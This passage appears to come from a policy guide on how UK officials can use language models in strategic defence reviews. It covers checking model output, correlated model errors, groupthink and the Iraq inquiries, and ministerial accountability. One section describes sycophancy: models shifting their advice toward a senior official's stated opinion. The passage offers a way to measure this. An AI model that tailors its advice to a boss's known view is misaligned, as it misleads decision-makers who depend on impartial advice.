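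Reviewers also tend to check surprising claims most closely. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Explanations did not affect their trust. The officers were clearly not following the system blindly, but reviewers who check claims this way will miss any error they already believe. An official who expects the rival to attack will probably examine a report of new minefields more closely than one of new mobile bridges. The team should therefore give each important claim to someone who would prefer it to be false. An air force officer, for example, could check the case for more tanks.

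### People and AI together

A person and a model should do better together than either would alone, because each can correct the other's mistakes. This works only if the person can tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an official working alone answers 80 correctly. The official reviews the model's answers, corrects five of its ten errors and mistakenly changes eight answers that were right. The final set has 87 correct answers, which is more than the official got alone but fewer than the model did.

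Advice can also make people less accurate, and the counts from the West Point study suggest that this happened to the civilians. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a right answer in 143 of 1,592 trials. If half the advice was correct, as the random assignment implies, correct advice led them to abandon a wrong answer in only about 78. For the cadets, the numbers are 20 and about 29, too close to show whether the advice helped or hurt. The advice in this experiment was no better than chance, so a good model would do less harm. But the civilians had no way of knowing how good the advice was, and many officials using a new tool are in the same position.

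The results were better in a German trial of a tool designed for intelligence work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave 29 soldiers half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 gas attack, using 50 news articles that all mentioned Syria and poison gas. The soldiers were studying for a master's degree in intelligence and were not yet working analysts. Fourteen had a tool that used a language model to answer questions and summarise articles, and also highlighted names and places. The other fifteen had a keyword search. The researchers marked both groups against answers from seven experienced analysts, who took nearly four hours on average.

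The soldiers with the tool averaged 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Their probability estimates for various claims were also closer to the experts'. They were no more confident than the other group, so there was no sign that the tool had made them overconfident.

Most of the gain came from questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. On questions that needed an argument, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Strategic reviews consist largely of such questions, and a team with months to read has less to gain from faster searching than a soldier with half an hour. The tool also got both trick questions wrong. When asked which other countries had taken part in the American air strike that followed, it found a passage that looked like an answer, although none had. A review team runs into this problem whenever the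 correct finding is that there is no evidence.

Nitzl and colleagues did not score the tool by itself, so their trial can't show whether the soldiers improved on its answers or the tool would have done better alone. A review team can test this by scoring officials alone, the model alone and officials with the model on 50 questions from past programmes whose answers are now known. If the model alone does best, the officials are probably changing answers that were right, and the team can require them to cite a source, such as an audit report, for every change.

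### Why better tools can get worse checks

As a tool improves, people may check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often from tools that were always highly accurate than from tools whose accuracy varied. Most people start skimming when they go hours without finding an error. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each claim and one claim in a hundred is wrong, more than three hours will pass, on average, between errors.

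Suppose a draft contains 200 factual claims and 3% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the six errors leaves three. The team then switches to a better model that gets only 1% of claims wrong. The reviewer now expects the text to be right and catches only a fifth of the two errors, leaving an average of 1.6. The switch cuts the model's errors by two-thirds but reduces the number that reach the minister by less than half.

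The better model is still the right choice here, because even if the reviewer stopped checking altogether, two errors would remain instead of three. A smaller improvement could leave more errors in the final text, though. If the new model got 2% of claims wrong and the reviewer caught a fifth of those four errors, 3.2 would remain, slightly more than before. A team that changes models therefore needs to measure again how many errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many the model makes.

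### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can do the tedious work of checking the first, but it is much better at finding wrong statements than missing ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They had models score each version against the transcript, then tested whether the flawed copy scored lower. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight ways of using a GPT model as the checker achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one had been removed. A Gemini model did somewhat better on omissions, at 0.68 with the one set-up that the researchers ran three times.

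Models probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no text for them to examine. Rewording the question and taking several votes did not solve the problem. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 6% of complete notes and 37% of notes with an omission, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. A review team can give a model the same two-step instruction when checking a summary against the responses, but should not treat a clean result as proof that the summary is complete.

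People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either. *For the record*, however, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there. For the few summaries that matter most, an official can do what helped the models and list the source's main points before opening the summary.

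### Planting errors to measure the check

A review team can test its own reviewers by hiding known errors in a draft and counting how many they find. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used the same method, putting deliberate errors into AI-written plans to test whether people relied on the plans too much.

One official, who takes no part in the checking, makes a copy of the draft and plants 20 errors in it. These should resemble the mistakes that models make:

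- a figure that differs from its source
- a real report cited for something it doesn't say
- a "likely" changed to "will"
- a minority view deleted from a summary

The official locks away a list of the changes, and the reviewers check the copy as they would any other draft. Suppose they find 12 of the 20 planted errors and six real ones. They have caught 60% of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, there were ten to begin with:

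6 ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 10

Six of those are now corrected, so about four remain.

This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted errors are often easier to find, because an official in a hurry might change 40 ships to 400, whereas a model is more likely to give the figure for the wrong year. If the reviewers had only a 30% chance of catching each real error, there were about 20 real errors and 14 remain undetected. The team can make the test more realistic by reusing model errors that it caught in earlier drafts.

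The estimate is also rough because 20 is a small sample. A result of 12 out of 20 could reflect a true catch rate of anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which would leave roughly two to nine errors undetected. The small number of real errors adds to the uncertainty. The team can still tell a check that works from one that catches almost nothing. It should also record which kinds of error got through, because reviewers who find every wrong figure but no missing caveats need a different procedure rather than more time.

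Reviewers should know that the team plants errors from time to time, but not which drafts contain them. If they know a draft is a test, they will read it more carefully than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Afterwards, the official must transfer the reviewers' corrections of real errors to the clean original and destroy the copy containing the planted ones, because a planted error could otherwise reach a minister.

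If planting errors seems too risky, two officials can check the same draft separately. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second official found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that six is about half the total. The draft would then contain about 12 errors, of which the two have found ten. This method tends to underestimate how many errors remain, because both officials will find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

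### The parallel run

All these checks look for errors in the model's output. But a model can also change a review's conclusions without saying anything false, through what it mentions first or leaves out. To detect this, the team needs a parallel run, in which one group answers the same question from the same evidence without the model.

A parallel run can also show whether people make the same mistakes as the model. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, hospital researchers audited 50 notes drafted by a model and found that six left something out. Six doctors had each written notes on those six cases without the model, and 21 of their 36 notes omitted the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't critical, but most of the doctors may have overlooked something important. Either way, an audit of the model's notes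 alone would have made common human omissions look like a fault specific to the model.

In a review, the team picks a question that could change a major decision, such as whether to spend £5 billion on drones or ammunition, and gives it to two groups, only one of which uses the model. Both groups get the original documents and the same amount of time. The group without the model must not see anything the model has written, including its summaries and list of themes. Each group seals its answer, reasons and supporting evidence before the two groups meet. The exercise has to happen early, because officials who have already read the model's analysis can't forget it.

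Two groups of officials will often disagree even if neither uses a model. If only one group uses the model and one works without it, the team can use a difference between them to decide where to look, but can't tell what caused it. Comparing more groups helps the team judge whether the difference is due to chance. Suppose three groups use the model and all choose drones, while three work without it and all choose ammunition. If the model made no difference and the groups simply happened to divide three against three, the split would separate the groups with the model from those without it one time in ten. With four groups of each kind, and an even split, the chance is one in 35.

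Few review teams can spare eight groups. Two pairs of officials can learn more from the exercise if they take turns using the model. Both pairs answer the same six questions, with the first pair using the model on three and the second pair using it on the other three. If whichever pair has the model leans towards new technology almost every time, the model is the likely cause. At half a day per question, this takes four officials three days.

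When the answers differ, the team should trace the difference back to the evidence. For example, the pair without the model may have relied on a report that ammunition would last only four days. If the other pair's summary didn't mention that report, the team knows how the model changed the conclusion and can correct it. If both pairs read the report but gave it different weight, they have an ordinary disagreement, which they can resolve by discussing it.

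The group without the model can also be wrong. In the German trial, the soldiers who had the tool came closer to the experts than those without it. The group without the model may also end up using some AI, because search engines now put machine-written answers above their results and officials may consult a chatbot out of habit. The team can ask both groups to log what they look up, and can limit the group without the model to the supplied documents.

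## Challenge and dissent

A parallel run can show a review team that its favoured conclusion is weak, but somebody then has to say so to colleagues who have spent months on it. When nobody does, people often blame groupthink. Groupthink theory has done badly in tests, although they do support the part about leaders who announce their views early. The theory also doesn't cover officials who have never discussed a question, but who can reach the same wrong answer by asking the same language model.

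### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, introduced groupthink in 1971 to explain how able people had made disastrous decisions together. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis developed the theory from four cases: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the American advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up.

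*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out the conditions that Janis thought produced groupthink. The essential one was cohesion, meaning that members feel close to the group and want to stay in it. The risk was greater if the group was cut off from outsiders, had a leader who pushed a view, lacked a methodical procedure or had members from similar backgrounds. Stress also increased the risk, especially if members saw little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

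Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe they can't fail, explain away warnings, assume their cause is moral and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Such a group considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

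### Which parts held up

The role of cohesion, which is central to the theory, has little support. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies, several of which found that cohesion had no effect. In three, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than other people did, perhaps because it is easier to contradict a friend.

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a view generally used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions, although one study found that such groups considered more alternatives. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, groups tended to adopt a solution that their leader had stated early, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. There is also some evidence that a methodical procedure helps.

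Reviews of historical cases have had similar results. In the review Esser considers the most rigorous, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared ten decisions with a description of ideal groupthink. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. Faults in how the group was organised and led predicted groupthink, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not. The researchers relied on books written after the outcomes were known, and a writer who knows that an invasion failed may look harder for faults in the meetings that led to it.

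Aldag is much more sceptical of the whole theory. He cites a 2000 experiment by Park that tested 23 of its predictions. Two held, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, adds that researchers have adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Aldag also points out that Janis meant the theory for extremely stressful decisions, such as those in a war. Most of a year-long strategic review is far less stressful.

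The head of a review team can therefore usefully withhold their preferred answer until everyone else has written theirs down, but has little reason to worry that the officials get on too well.

### How the Iraq inquiries used the idea

Official inquiries adopted the word "groupthink" after the invasion of Iraq. In July 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee reported on why American agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* quotes the committee's finding that the agencies had "suffered from a collective presumption" that the weapons programmes were active and growing. Analysts treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence against the presumption, and the agencies did not use their formal procedures for challenging assumptions.

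The agencies had prepared their 2002 estimate in under three weeks and skipped the usual panel of outside experts. A senior official told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. But a panel can look for gaps in the evidence even if all its members already agree with the conclusion. Outside experts might have noticed how little the agencies had learned since United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

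In Britain, Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, led a review of the same failure and reported in the same month. Davis and Persbo (2004), in *After the Butler Report*, say that he, like the Senate committee, attributed the failings to groupthink rather than to individuals. Davis and Persbo think a few simple precautions, such as setting up sub-groups to play devil's advocate, might have prevented the errors.

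The *Executive Summary* of the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, recommends involving a senior minister whose department has no stake in the decision, to "mitigate any tendency towards group-think". It suggests that the Chancellor, the Deputy Prime Minister or Robin Cook, a former Foreign Secretary with known concerns about the Iraq policy, could have provided some challenge. The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's Tenth Report of Session 2016–17* (2018) says that ministers' advisers now also draw on outside experts to test conventional wisdom.

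These inquiries used Janis's term "groupthink" for a shared, unquestioned assumption, but none of them tested his theory. Aldag accepts this use as long as people don't treat it as evidence for the full model. Using the term can also lead investigators to stop before they ask where the assumption came from.

PBS (2004) reports that Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's chairman, called Iraq "a global intelligence failure" that wasn't limited to the American agencies. Analysts in different countries don't sit in the same meetings, so pressure to conform within one group can't fully explain why they made the same mistake. Shared sources may explain more of it. For example, the American judgement that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, whom American intelligence agencies had never been able to question directly. Analysts who received that informant's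 claims from an ally could have made the same error without any pressure to conform.

### Agreement without pressure

When advisers consult the same language model, their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Suppose a Treasury official, a naval officer and an academic each ask the same model how long a war with a rival would last, and each arrives at the meeting expecting six months. The chair sees three specialists from different backgrounds agree and takes this as strong confirmation. The usual remedies for groupthink, such as a secret ballot or a chair who welcomes criticism, would not help, because all three sincerely believe the answer.

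Consulting different companies' models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten possible answers, 349 models were compared. When two of them were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

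Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because some wrong answers are tempting, and people make the same mistakes as each other too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that switches to two more accurate models will get fewer errors, but the models may share a larger proportion of those that remain. Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

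Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3.

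The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would therefore be perfectly correlated, even if they had reasoned differently, because neither could foresee the result. A fair comparison would use people's forecasts of the same events, made with the same information.

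Spiro also found, independently of that calculation, that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A team that asked all three how likely a rival was to attack by 2030 might get three figures that were too high, and averaging them would not correct this. The models are old, so a team should check whether its own model has the same tendency.

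Spiro also looked for signs that people were absorbing the models' errors. He followed 179 questions on a forecasting website that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The users' combined forecasts did not detectably shift towards the models' answers, beyond the general movement towards the truth, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. These users were also much better forecasters than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than an official would have on an unfamiliar subject.

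### What five advisers are worth

When advisers' errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. When their errors are correlated, less of it cancels. If the advisers are equally accurate and don't all lean the same way, a simple formula gives the number of independent advisers that they are worth:

number of advisers ÷ (1 + (number of advisers − 1) × correlation)

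For five advisers whose errors correlate at 0.6, this is:

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.5

Averaging five advisers' estimates cuts the error variance to 20% of one adviser's if their errors are independent. If each adviser's error has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other four, averaging cuts the variance only to 68%.

| Correlation between errors | What 5 advisers are worth | What 100 advisers are worth |
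|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column shows why consulting more people doesn't solve the problem. At 0.6, a hundred advisers are worth less than two independent ones. Adding a sixth adviser who uses the same model as the other five raises the group's value only from 1.47 to 1.50 independent advisers. An equally accurate sixth adviser who works independently raises it to about 2.5 if the team gives that person's estimate about 40% of the weight, or to 2 if the team simply averages all six estimates.

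The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption about officials who share a model. It is unrelated to the 60% in Kim's study, which is a rate of agreement. A team can estimate its own correlation by having officials forecast the costs of past programmes, first without the model and then with it, and comparing how closely their errors match in each case. Twenty programmes would give only a rough estimate, but enough to tell 0.2 from 0.8.

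Five officials who all rely on the same excellent language model may be closer to the truth than five who each rely on their own patchy knowledge. But it is a mistake to count their agreement as five separate confirmations, because their answers share a source. A chair can avoid this mistake by asking each person, before the discussion, where their answer came from.

### When the boss's view is in the prompt

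*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has shown. Buying a better model may not fix this. When 14 models were tested under pressure, the most accurate were often the easiest to sway.

Sycophancy matters most when the model is agreeing with a senior person's view. Suppose the head of a review writes a note saying money should move from tanks to drones. Ten officials paste the note into their prompts as background, and the model leans towards drones in all ten analyses. The head then receives ten papers in favour and may reasonably feel reassured, because they have put no pressure on anybody.

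This resembles what happened in Leana's groups when the leader spoke first, but people in those groups kept some private doubts even as they went along with the leader. Such doubts can come out later, in casual conversation or under a new boss. An official who has read a well-argued analysis in favour of drones, however, may have no doubts left to voice.

A review team can measure the effect in an afternoon by asking the model to choose between drones and tanks 30 times, each in a new conversation. Ten prompts include no one's opinion, ten add "the Chief of the Defence Staff favours drones", and ten add that the Chief opposes them. If the model recommends drones six, nine and three times respectively, the Chief's opinion is probably changing the advice, because a gap as large as that between nine and three would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

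Some of that change could be defensible, since the Chief may have information that the model lacks. In that case, the official should include the Chief's reason in the prompt, but not the Chief's rank or opinion. The model can then use the reason, and a colleague can check it. Officials also need to know which files an assistant can search, because one that can read the department's shared folders may find the note even if nobody pastes it in.

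### A model as devil's advocate

A model can also be used to generate counterarguments to a group's view in seconds. Recent experiments suggest that this changes how groups discuss a question, but the evidence that it changes their decisions is weaker.

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each person had two more that the others could not see. Each person's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts. A review team is often in this position, with one official who knows about dockyards and another who knows about pensions.

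In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or, if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, argue for another candidate. It was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without a model. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

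The experiment didn't include groups whose model could only play devil's advocate, so it can't show how much that role contributed. The gain is also hard to interpret because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with the model. The model may therefore have helped some groups by persuading a lone holdout to join a majority that was already right. That is useful when members earn a bonus for agreeing on the best candidate, as they did here, but in a strategic review the holdout may be the only person who has noticed a problem.

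Group members also mentioned few of the six private facts about the best candidate, an average of 1.7 without a model and 2.3 when the model wrote to the whole group. Córdova and colleagues cite another experiment in which a model led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

Strangers of equal rank have little to lose by disagreeing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of unequal rank, which are closer to those in a ministry. The researchers put 96 South Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the junior that the seniors would help decide the junior's pay. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without a language model and one with it.

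In half the groups, the model regularly posted its own counterarguments. The atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In the other half, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took a larger part in these discussions but felt less safe and less satisfied, possibly because they had to watch the seniors dismiss their arguments as a machine's without being able to defend them.

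Overall, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Neither option was objectively right, so this doesn't show that the decisions were bad, but it suggests that a more pleasant discussion doesn't necessarily give the junior much more influence. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes similar reactions to a model that played devil's advocate. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it better to save the effort if the outcome would be the same. The paper also suggests that too much challenge could overload a group and discourage it from using the model.

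A review team that uses a model to raise objections should clearly label the model's posts. In Lee's experiment, the seniors did not know that some of the model's objections came from the junior. A department that passed off an official's views as a model's would have trouble defending the practice and would lose the chance to ask the official how they knew.

### Real and role-played dissent

Groups appointed people to argue the other side long before language models existed. Lee and colleagues cite 2001 research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and co-authors, which found that a person who really disagrees stimulates better thinking in a group than one who plays the part. Colleagues can discount an argument if they know the person making it doesn't believe it, and someone who is acting may raise only objections that the group already knows how to answer.

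By that standard, a model is closer to the actor, because everyone knows it would argue the opposite if asked, and nobody has to persuade it before the meeting can end. It does avoid one drawback of the role, since a human devil's advocate can become unpopular by challenging powerful colleagues. It may also produce arguments that no one in the room has heard. None of the experiments above compared a model with a person who sincerely disagreed, so it is unclear how much of Nemeth's finding applies to models.

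The safest use is probably to help a real dissenter. Suppose most of a team favours drones, but one logistics officer thinks the army will run out of shells first. The officer can use a model to find the relevant figures, anticipate the replies and turn the doubt into a two-page case, then present it in person. The team benefits from the model's speed and still hears the case from someone who believes it and can answer questions about it.

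If nobody on the team disagrees, the head can ask an outsider, such as a retired officer who has criticised the policy in print. If there is no time for that, the head can use a model instead. It should come from a different company than the team's current model, and it should get the original evidence without the team's draft or the head's opinion. This removes some of the reasons the two models might agree, but it won't make their errors independent.

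### The UK defence review's challenge panels

The UK defence review relied on people for challenge. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that experts in 35 working groups assessed the responses and that each group wrote an "out-note" for the next stage of the review. On 3 December 2024, Lord Robertson told MPs that all the "review and challenge groups" had finished. He called the approach novel and said the reviewers "don't have to seek consensus".

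This freedom addresses a weakness of earlier reviews, in which the army, navy and air force fought over money and officials looked for wording that all three could accept. External reviewers can recommend something that every service dislikes. General Barrons said that some people in the ministry might think they could "humour us and then go back to normal jockeying", but he saw no sign that the government or senior defence leaders would allow it.

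But reviewers who don't need consensus can also ignore their critics. Three people who already agree may find a panel as easy to overrule as an admiral. Robertson's remark describes what the reviewers were allowed to do, not how often a panel changed their minds.

The panels also finished before the reviewers had completed a first draft, so they could question the evidence and early ideas but not the wording of the conclusions. For example, a panel that saw only the evidence in November could not have noticed if "likely" had become "will" by March.

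It is also unclear whether the panels read the responses themselves or worked from the AI tool's groupings and summaries. If all 35 used the same summaries, they would all have missed whatever the tool left out. If it left out missile batteries that fail in the cold, for example, no panel would have asked about them, and the lack of questions from 35 panels would have been no more reassuring than the lack of questions from one.

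### What a panel should see

The Senate committee's report on Iraq describes an inadequate challenge to an intelligence judgement. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had been trying to buy were for enriching uranium. Contractors reviewed the evidence for the agency, but they saw only what it gave them, did not question other agencies, and finished in a day. The committee refused to count the review as a challenge and treated it as an example of groupthink.

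A review team that uses a language model should give its panel three things that a polished draft leaves out.

The panel needs the original documents behind the main judgements, every response that fitted no theme, and a random sample of about 100 other responses. Members should read the sample and write down their own main points before they see the draft or any summary, so that neither influences their reading. Officials should seal their estimates for the same reason.

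The team should give the panel the options it rejected, with a one-line reason for each, so that the panel can check whether the reasons still hold. An option that the team dropped in September because it cost too much may look different in January if the preferred one has doubled in price. The panel should also see which options came from a model and which from people, since a list written mostly by a model may leave out concessions or other unfashionable choices.

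The panel should see the exact prompts because a summary such as "we asked the model to compare the options" hides how the team worded the request. A panel member who reads "explain why drones offer the best value" can see that the prompt assumed the conclusion. The panel should also check whether the prompts included senior people's opinions or figures that could anchor the answer, and whether they left out relevant facts. It can then reverse a prompt's premise, run it again and compare the answers.

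For each of the dozen or so judgements that the review depends on, the team can give the panel the prompts that produced the evidence or wording it used. The panel doesn't need the rest, and officials may experiment less freely with a model if they expect every prompt to be read. Some might switch to a private account to avoid scrutiny. Classified material limits who can sit on the panel, but three members with clearance to read the sources are better than ten who can read only a summary.

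The choice of panel members matters as much as the papers. Chilcot's point about ministers applies here, so at least one member should have no stake in the result. Another should have already argued for a different conclusion. At least one should prepare without using a language model, so that their errors are less likely to match the team's.

The panel should meet twice, once before drafting and once when the main judgements are in their final wording. At the second meeting, it should compare those sentences with the experts' originals and go through the objections it raised at the first. The team should answer each objection in writing, either by changing the text or by explaining why it has not. If the panel raises 20 objections and the team rejects them all, the head of the review should ask someone outside the team to read the reasons.

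## Putting the advice to ministers

Once a review team has settled its conclusions, officials put them to a minister in a ministerial submission, usually a few pages long with a recommendation on the first. The minister may have 15 minutes for it and will seldom read the supporting evidence. This system works only if the officials who signed the submission know the reasons for their recommendation, and a language model can weaken that knowledge even when everyone follows the rules.

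### What officials and ministers owe each other

*The Civil Service code*, which forms part of every UK civil servant's contract, requires officials to base their advice on evidence, present the options and facts accurately, keep accurate official records, and correct errors as soon as possible. They must not ignore inconvenient facts or knowingly mislead ministers.

In a 1985 note, Sir Robert Armstrong, then head of the Civil Service, told officials to give "honest and impartial advice, without fear or favour", whether or not the minister would like it. The note, which is reproduced in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, leaves policy to the minister and gives the civil service no constitutional role separate from the government's. An official who pastes the minister's known view into a sycophantic model and passes on the agreeable result has failed in the duty to give honest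 and impartial advice, perhaps without noticing.

Under the October 2025 edition of the UK government's *Ministerial Code*, ministers should in return "demand and welcome candid advice" and give due weight to what impartial officials tell them. They don't have to follow the advice, but they must account to Parliament for their department's policies and decisions, including those based on bad advice.

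The law treats ministers and their officials almost as one. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary on 10 November, traced this to the Carltona principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's. She said that this remains the core principle of the Civil Service. It comes from a 1943 court case about a factory that the wartime government had requisitioned. Lord Greene warned in that case that a minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it would have to answer for that in Parliament.

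The Carltona principle concerns legal decisions by officials. A language model is not an official, so the principle gives its output no authority. Greene's warning still applies politically. If a department relies on a model that is unfit for the task, the minister has to answer for that choice too.

Spending has a separate line of responsibility. The UK government's *Government Submission to Standards Matter 2* explains that a department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for how the department uses public money. Under Treasury rules, accounting officers must object to spending that is improper, unworkable or poor value. A minister who wants to go ahead anyway can give a written direction, and is then personally responsible for the decision.

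Suppose a review recommends spending £5 billion on ammunition, and the cost estimate began as a rough figure from a language model. The permanent secretary has to be able to tell MPs why that estimate was good enough, and a competent committee would not be satisfied with the answer that the team used an approved tool.

### How warnings disappear

Officials have failed in these duties without using AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraq compared the assessments that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) had written for ministers with the dossier that the government published in September 2002. The dossier left out warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of the judgements. It also repeated a report that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain what sort of weapons the report was thought to mean. Butler concluded that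 readers might have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

That loss occurred in communicating with the public. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found a related failure in the JIC's advice to the Prime Minister. In the dossier's foreword, Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the JIC should have made clear to Blair that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

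Both inquiries also criticised how ministers made decisions. Butler found that officials had written excellent papers on Iraq, but that the Cabinet and its committees never discussed them. Ministers outside a small circle mostly heard oral briefings, which are hard to question on the spot. Chilcot found that some of the meetings where Blair and a few colleagues settled policy had no minutes.

The most striking gap concerned the legal case for the war. In March 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, asked Blair to confirm his view that Iraq had committed further breaches of a United Nations resolution. Blair's office confirmed it the next day. Thirteen years later, after reading many government papers, Chilcot could not establish what Blair had based that view on. He concluded that, given the gravity of the decision, someone should have asked Goldsmith for written advice.

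Other countries put more of this in law, with mixed results. Australia's Public Service Act requires advice that is frank, honest, timely and based on the best available evidence. The Act did not prevent the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used crude income averaging to claim back welfare payments. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials in one department had warned that the method would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said no new legislation was needed.

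American law requires federal agencies to create records that adequately document their decisions. Britain has laws on which records to preserve but no general legal duty to create them, so it relies largely on the record-keeping line in the Civil Service Code. This matters for prompts because an official may not think of a chat as a document, and closing the window may destroy the only evidence of how a question was put.

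### Vouching for someone else's reasoning

Officials have always signed papers that rest on work they could not have done themselves. For example, a director who recommends a warship has not calculated the stability of its hull. Some conclusions are also much easier to check than to reach. Few people could quickly find the two numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute.

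Officials can check some of a model's findings in a strategic review without knowing how the model produced them. For example, if a model flags that two cost tables include the same ships, an official can confirm this by looking at the tables.

No quick test can confirm a judgement such as "the rival is arming because it fears an attack". To vouch for it, an official has to follow the argument from the evidence. If a human analyst wrote it, the official can ask what nearly changed the analyst's mind, and the analyst has a reputation to lose. A model will also answer that question, but its answer is newly generated text, which may be a sensible argument without describing how the model reached its first conclusion.

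A head of review can fairly easily test whether an official can vouch for a judgement by taking the paper away, closing the model and asking for the two best reasons to believe the judgement and the best reason to doubt it. An official who has worked through the sources will manage this in five minutes, while one who has only approved a fluent paragraph will probably repeat its wording.

By this standard, an official can use a model heavily and still give honest advice. An official who asked a model for objections, traced the sources it suggested and changed their mind twice may understand the subject better than a colleague who wrote every word themselves but relied on habit.

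### What a signature is worth

The government usually answers that responsibility stays with the person who signs. This has important advantages. Parliament knows whom to call, and nobody can shift responsibility to a supplier. Someone who expects to take the blame for an error also has a reason to look for it, which no one in the department would have if responsibility passed to the software.

Requiring a director to sign a paper doesn't give them more time to check it, and neither does disciplining directors who sign papers containing errors. If a paper makes 60 factual claims, one of them false, a director with half an hour who spends two minutes on each claim can check 15. That gives a 25% chance of reaching the false one. Three directors in four would therefore sign the paper in good faith, even if they caught every error in the claims they checked.

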